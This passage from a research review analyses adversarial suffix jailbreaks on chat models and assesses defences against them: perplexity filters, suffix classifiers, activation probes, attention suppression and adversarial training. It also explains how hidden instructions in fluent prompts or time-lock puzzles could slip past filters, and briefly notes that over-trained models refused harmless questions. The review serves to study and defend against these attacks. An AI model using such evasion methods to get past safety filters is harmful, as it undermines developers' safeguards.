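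Other attacks suggest that adversarial suffixes work through the model's normal processing. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention moves away from the unsafe part of a request across different models and kinds of jailbreak. In Kwon's experiments, blocking attention to the supplied beginning of the reply made harmful continuations less common, even in a base model with no safety training. There the rate fell from 64% to 25%, while a matched control left it at 64%. This attack seems to work mainly because language models continue the text they are given, and it seems not to need a mechanism that specifically disables safety training.

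Kwon's result may not apply to suffixes, because they come before the reply and can change how the model represents the request. A similar control would test whether GCG suffixes also dominate the template tokens in a base model. If they did, their dominance would be a general property of how these models process such strings, and safety training wouldn't be needed to explain it.

The best evidence for overload is that GCG suffixes contributed much more to the attention output than even forceful written instructions, and that the request almost disappeared from that output in some layers. Overload also fits the link between dominance and universality, because a suffix that drowns out the request should work on many different requests. But a suffix that acted as a general instruction to comply would also work on many requests, and it would show high dominance if the model gave it a lot of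 weight.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also recalculated dominance along a fixed direction, the average difference in attention output between successful and failed attacks, and it was again related to universality. The more universal suffixes therefore seem to push activations both strongly and in a common direction. This fits poorly with the idea that the suffixes only add a lot of noise to the template tokens. The researchers leave open which features that direction involves.

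Researchers could help separate these possibilities by restoring the request's usual contribution at the template tokens while leaving the suffix's contribution unchanged. If the model refused again, the attack would depend mainly on reducing the request's contribution, but if it still complied, what the suffix adds would matter more. Suffixes appear to act through the normal route but with unusual strength, and it is unclear whether they carry anything that counts as content. The largest model in these studies is Vicuna-13B, so it is also unclear how far this applies to the much larger models now in use.

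A suffix may not need any connection with harmful requests to weaken refusal. *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that some strings learned from harmless data also weaken it, although others do not. This suggests that refusal shares some of the model's internal mechanisms with features useful for ordinary requests. The overlap could come from superposition, or the features might compete to shape the start of the reply.

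## Whether useful features can be separated from vulnerabilities

If strings learned from harmless data can weaken refusal, a developer who wants to stop adversarial suffixes can't simply block the vulnerabilities and keep the useful features. The same pattern can be useful because of what it predicts and also be a vulnerability because it can make a model act against its developer's intentions. For example, users often put their request in the last sentence of a message, so it helps a model to give that sentence extra weight, but adversarial suffixes also go at the end of the message.

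Developers can also want different things from the same pattern. A company might sell one model both to hospitals and as a homework helper for children. If a user asks about lethal doses of a painkiller, the company would want a full answer in the hospital product but not in the homework helper, even though the prompt, weights and activations are identical. Vulnerabilities therefore can't be identified from the text and the model alone, without specifying what the developer wants.

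Whether people can read the text is a separate matter, which gives four combinations.

| | Effect the developer intended | Effect the developer did not intend |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | A plain question gets a correct answer | A made-up story persuades a chat model to drop its rules |
| Unreadable text | A garbled prompt gets the same answer as the question it stands for | An adversarial suffix gets an answer to a request the model would refuse |

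Defences against adversarial suffixes mostly try to distinguish unreadable, harmful text from readable, harmless text. This is easy because the two differ in both readability and harm. Testing a defence on readable harmful text and unreadable harmless text shows whether it detects harm or only unreadability.

### Filters for unreadable text

The simplest defence measures a prompt's perplexity and rejects the prompt if the score is too high. Alon and Kamfonas proposed this in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023). In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested it on five chat models, each scoring its own input. One version of their filter averaged the score over the whole prompt, and another checked stretches of ten tokens and rejected the prompt if any stretch scored too high.

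Both versions caught practically every GCG suffix. They also rejected some of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, 6.3% on average for the whole-prompt version and 8.9% for the windowed one. The rate varied between models, from 2.7% with Falcon to 11.1% with Vicuna for the whole-prompt version.

Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests written in plain English. By design, the filter let all of them through and left the model to refuse them. An example in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows that perplexity has little to do with meaning. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237, but "This film is goodd", with one extra letter, scores 1,045.

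Perplexity is also a poor guide to which words matter. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself" on four open models. The words that made one sentence wrong had more influence than other words, but they never explained the whole difference in perplexity, and on the two grammar tests they explained at most half of it. A filter that looks for spikes in perplexity may therefore miss the harmful tokens.

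*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports similar results for Google's Gemini models when attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish but badly against one that produces readable text. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could set off false alarms.

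### Why most alarms would be false

False alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. If a share $r$ of prompts are attacks, and a filter catches a share $h$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless prompts, then the share of flagged prompts that are attacks is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{rh}{rh+(1-r)f}$$

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless prompts. Out of a million prompts, it would flag all 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless prompts, so 99% of its alarms would be false. At the 6.3% false-alarm rate that Jain and colleagues measured, it would flag about 630 harmless prompts for every attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

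Such a filter can still be useful. Jain and colleagues suggest passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them. If a second check also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave about 100 harmless prompts beside the 100 attacks. But two checks that both react to strange text wouldn't be independent, since a page of unusual code, for example, would probably set off both.

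### A filter trained on suffixes

A trained classifier can do better than a single threshold. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) built a filter that splits a prompt into sentence-like segments, uses a small BERT model to classify them, and deletes any that look like part of an adversarial suffix before the prompt reaches the model under attack. They trained and tested the classifier on about 419,000 machine-generated suffixes, each attached to an ordinary instruction.

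The classifier had an F1 score of 98.4% on held-out examples. F1 combines the share of suffix segments that a classifier finds with the share of the segments it flags that really are suffixes. But every prompt in this test set contained a suffix, so adversarial segments were far more common than they would be in real use, and the score can't be used in the calculation above.

They then ran attacks with up to 20 suffixes per harmful request and counted a success if any of them worked.

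| Model attacked | Attack success without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, first set of suffixes | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, stronger suffixes | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, stronger suffixes | 18.4% | 3.9% |

These are large reductions, although the GPT-3.5 result doesn't fit the abstract's claim of "below 4%". In one failure, the filter removed all the obvious gibberish but left the words "involves grammar" after the request, and GPT-3.5 still complied. The researchers blame a poorly aligned model, and that may be right, but the example also shows that a filter for strange text can leave behind ordinary words that still affect the model's response.

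Attackers can defeat the whole-prompt perplexity filter by repeating parts of a prompt, because repeated text is very predictable and lowers the prompt's average perplexity. The trained filter also worked fairly well against these attacks, cutting their success rate from 80% to 18% in a test of 50 attacks on GPT-3.5.

Khachaturov and Mullins ran the filter on standard benchmarks that contain no attacks, though they don't give a false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts. Accuracy changed by at most 1% on arithmetic problems. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, it fell by 3.9% for Mistral-7B and 5.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The filter only deletes text, so losses of that size suggest that it deleted harmless text. The researchers had to add a rule that protects segments consisting only of words like "question" or "answer".

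The classifier's training data contrasted adversarial suffixes with normal instructions, which are again the bottom right and top left cells. The classifier never had to distinguish an adversarial suffix from a harmless evil twin, so it could have scored well just by detecting text that doesn't look like English.

### Readable prompts with the same power

Filters of this kind work only if attackers need gibberish. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, tested how far readable but irrelevant text can steer a model. They had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 system prompts (instructions that apply to a whole conversation) about things like tone, ritual or an imaginary persona. A word filter rejected any that mentioned the task. The researchers tried the rest on training questions, had Qwen write new versions of the best five, and repeated this for three rounds, without using gradients.

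Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the irrelevant prompts from this search. It averaged 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt, an instruction to break a problem into simpler steps, and 68.0% with PromptWizard, a tool that writes prompts for a particular task. On the three smaller models, the best alternative scored slightly higher than the irrelevant prompts.

Some of the large model's gain probably comes from avoiding prompts that reduce its accuracy. It solved 92.0% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems with an irrelevant prompt but only 54.1% with one of the standard prompts, which suggests that some standard prompts hurt its performance. The main comparison also doesn't include an irrelevant prompt chosen without a search. Without that control, it is hard to tell whether the odd wording helps or the model just works well without instructions on how to reason.

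Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that make a model choose wrong answers or always choose the first option, and compared readable prompts with gibberish ones. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each goal on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each.

| Model | Right answer: readable | Gibberish | Wrong answer: readable | Gibberish | First option: readable | Gibberish |
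|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32.2 | 29.3 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.9 | 29.3 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 63.9 | 38.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33.3 | 35.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.4 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 63.3 | 99.7 | 56.7 |

Gibberish and readable prompts each won on two of the four models, both at producing right answers and at producing wrong ones, despite the paper's claim that gibberish matches or beats readable prompts at both. Most of the margins were two or three points, which means little because the test seems to have had only 90 questions. A model that guesses at random is wrong 75% of the time, so a prompt that merely confused the model would produce nearly as many wrong answers as the prompts tested.

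Readable text clearly worked best for making models choose the first option. With Qwen3.5-27B, it even beat a direct command to do so, which worked 92.2% of the time. But these prompts weren't truly irrelevant, because the researchers had asked for themes of being first, which hint at the desired choice. Prompts with subtler goals mostly failed. Those meant to make Qwen3.5-27B answer arithmetic problems with prime numbers got a prime 15.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a direct command.

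The gibberish here also differs from a GCG suffix because a language model wrote it on request, and it kept enough English to specify the form of the answer. So the experiment is good evidence that readable text can shift a model's behaviour in ways that aren't apparent from its wording, but it can't show that readable text is as powerful as strings found by token-by-token search.

Being readable didn't make the prompts work well across models, either. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on GSM8K with a prompt found for it, but Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.8% with that same prompt, compared with 53.2% with its own. A readable prompt may depend on a quirk of one model, just as a garbled string may.

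*BayesPrompt* comes closer to a fair comparison because its search for fluent prompts has the same target as GCG. Ordinary GCG often gives the answer a higher probability, but the model may still not produce it. Nando Tezoh and colleagues show four examples in which GCG started from random tokens. Judging by the printed replies, the GCG string produced the intended answer in one example and the readable prompt did in two.

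The readable prompts often differed in meaning from the original questions. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", the original question was who had won the French Grand Prix in 2018, and the search found "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". A person can read that prompt but couldn't work out the original question from it.

The starting point also made a large difference. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues started GCG from a fluent question and kept the fluency term in its loss, it came fairly close to their own method in both readability and effect. This matters for perplexity filters because Jain and colleagues had found that attacks on refusal lost most of their power when the search also had to keep perplexity low, which they attributed to the weakness of 2023 search methods. The GCG result suggests that some of that loss did come from the search method and not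 from any deep link between gibberish and control. But it was obtained with harmless questions and a small model, so it doesn't show that attacks on refusal can now keep perplexity low without losing power.

### Detection inside the model

A defence could examine the model's activations instead of the text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Melamed, McCabe and Huang used one to separate optimised prompts from natural ones. Their probe detects unnatural text, so using it to detect attacks assumes that unnatural text is harmful and natural text is harmless.

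A probe meant to detect harmful prompts can score highly even if it only detects strange text. Suppose a test has 100 plain questions and 100 adversarial suffixes. A probe for strangeness and a probe for harmful effect would both score 100%. If the test also included 100 harmless garbled prompts and 100 readable jailbreaks, the probe for strangeness would get all 200 wrong and fall to 50%, while the probe for harm would still score 100%. Without these added prompts, researchers can't tell from the scores which kind of probe they have built.

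The dominance score has a similar problem, though it is closer to the mechanism of the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that scores varied widely among failed attacks, including those that ended in the same refusal. A detection threshold set for GCG suffixes would probably also miss handwritten jailbreaks, which scored lower.

A probe that better fits the definition of a vulnerability would check, at the template tokens, whether the model represents the request as harmful and whether it is about to refuse. Both readings are low for a harmless garbled prompt and high for an ordinary harmful request. A high harmfulness reading with a low refusal reading would point to an attack, whatever the text looked like. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which makes this possible in principle. The probe would fail against attacks that lower both readings,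 such as the one *HARC* describes.

### Suppressing the suffix's influence

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to disable suffixes without detecting them first. Their method takes the contributions that the user's tokens make to the template tokens through attention, and shrinks the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. Because it doesn't detect suffixes, it does this for every prompt, harmful or not.

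They tested it on 1,500 GCG attacks per model and used AlpacaEval and MMLU to measure its cost.

| Model | Attack success before | After | AlpacaEval before | After | MMLU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6% | 63.4% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

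Attack success fell by more than half on every model, while scores on the other tests fell by about two points or less. This is the best evidence that suffixes rely on something ordinary prompts mostly don't need, and it is also evidence that dominance helps cause the attacks' success. The reverse experiment supports this causal role, since suffixes became more universal when the researchers rewarded high attention to the suffix during the search.

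Those two tests consist mainly of fairly short, self-contained questions, so they leave out much of what people do with chat models. Suppose a user pastes in a 5,000-token contract and ends with "List only the termination dates, in French." The instruction is perhaps 15 tokens, or 0.3% of the prompt, but it should largely determine the reply. A method that shrinks the strongest 1% of contributions could shrink every contribution from this instruction, and the model might then summarise the contract in English. In a short attack prompt, by contrast, the suffix may be half the text, so the method would shrink only a small part of what the suffix contributes.

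The tests also don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. A method that gives the original request more influence could make such refusals more common. The overlap in wording between replies with and without the defense was 0.55 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the replies may have changed considerably, although Ben-Tov and colleagues describe them as highly similar. They also took their suffixes from searches on undefended models. A search against the defended model might find suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker contributions.

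### Training against attacks

Another option is adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Jain and colleagues note that, for image classifiers, this is the strongest known defence in several areas but usually reduces accuracy. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, accuracy falls because a classifier that learns to ignore non-robust features loses real information.

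It is largely unknown whether adversarial training also makes language models lose useful features. One obstacle is the computation needed to make the attacks. An image attack for training can take as few as one to five gradient computations, while the GCG attack that Jain and colleagues studied used 513,000 model evaluations. They tried their own versions of adversarial training and concluded that it was still an open problem for language models. Khachaturov and Mullins cite work in which aggressive safety training made models refuse harmless questions. This made the models less useful, but they may have just become quicker to refuse, without losing any features.

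In the most relevant experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about jumbled sentences. The training did not hurt its performance on normal text, but it removed an ability that would be useful on jumbled text. Whether training removes useful features therefore depends on the data used to measure usefulness.

No published study seems to have tested this directly, though the experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could measure how well a chat model answers questions about Duan and colleagues' unnatural contexts, train it to resist GCG suffixes, and measure again. If its answers about unnatural contexts got worse as resistance grew, while its answers about natural contexts didn't, suffixes and unnatural strings would probably rely on some of the same mechanisms. If its answers about unnatural contexts stayed as good, the ability to use those contexts would be separable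 from the vulnerability to suffixes, at least to that extent.

### In practice and in principle

The practical argument for separation is that people rarely need unreadable prompts. A developer who blocks all such strings may discard some useful features, but almost no user will notice, provided that code, mathematics, foreign languages and rare names still get through. The defence only has to cover the strings attackers can find with reasonable effort, and for GCG suffixes the filters and the suppression method already stop most attacks that would otherwise succeed. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks designed before the defence. The defence is most likely to fail against readable attacks and searches that take it into account.

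The argument that useful features can't, in principle, be separated from vulnerabilities comes from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The construction in the proof doesn't use gibberish.

Suppose users begin a question with "Please" or "Could you", then write "explain" or "describe", then "briefly" or "in short", choosing each option equally often. Each choice can encode one bit of a hidden message, so the prompt can carry three bits. An attacker can encrypt a harmful instruction so that it looks like random bits, then use those bits to make the choices. The resulting prompt is still an ordinary, polite question, but a model built for the purpose can recover the bits, decrypt the instruction and follow it.

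To keep a filter from reading a hidden message that the model can read, Ball and colleagues use a *time-lock puzzle*, an encryption that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open. The proof assumes that the filter uses much less computation than the model, so the model can open the puzzle and the filter can't. The result wouldn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but then the filter itself would have to be made safe. Two further versions replace the puzzle with secret or public keys. They defeat even much slower filters, but require a model that cooperates with the attacker. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, as long as the hidden message survives the rewriting.

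The proof shows that such models exist, but the researchers admit that the ones they construct are contrived. Nothing suggests that an ordinary chat model solves time-lock puzzles hidden in its users' choice of words. The researchers respond that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, an attacker took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw once seen as theoretical.

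The theorem also applies only to filters outside the model. The model has to decode the hidden instruction to follow it, which puts the instruction somewhere in its activations, where a probe might find it. Ball and colleagues therefore conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. Their result doesn't establish what a developer should look for there, or whether a probe could recognise the decoded instruction.
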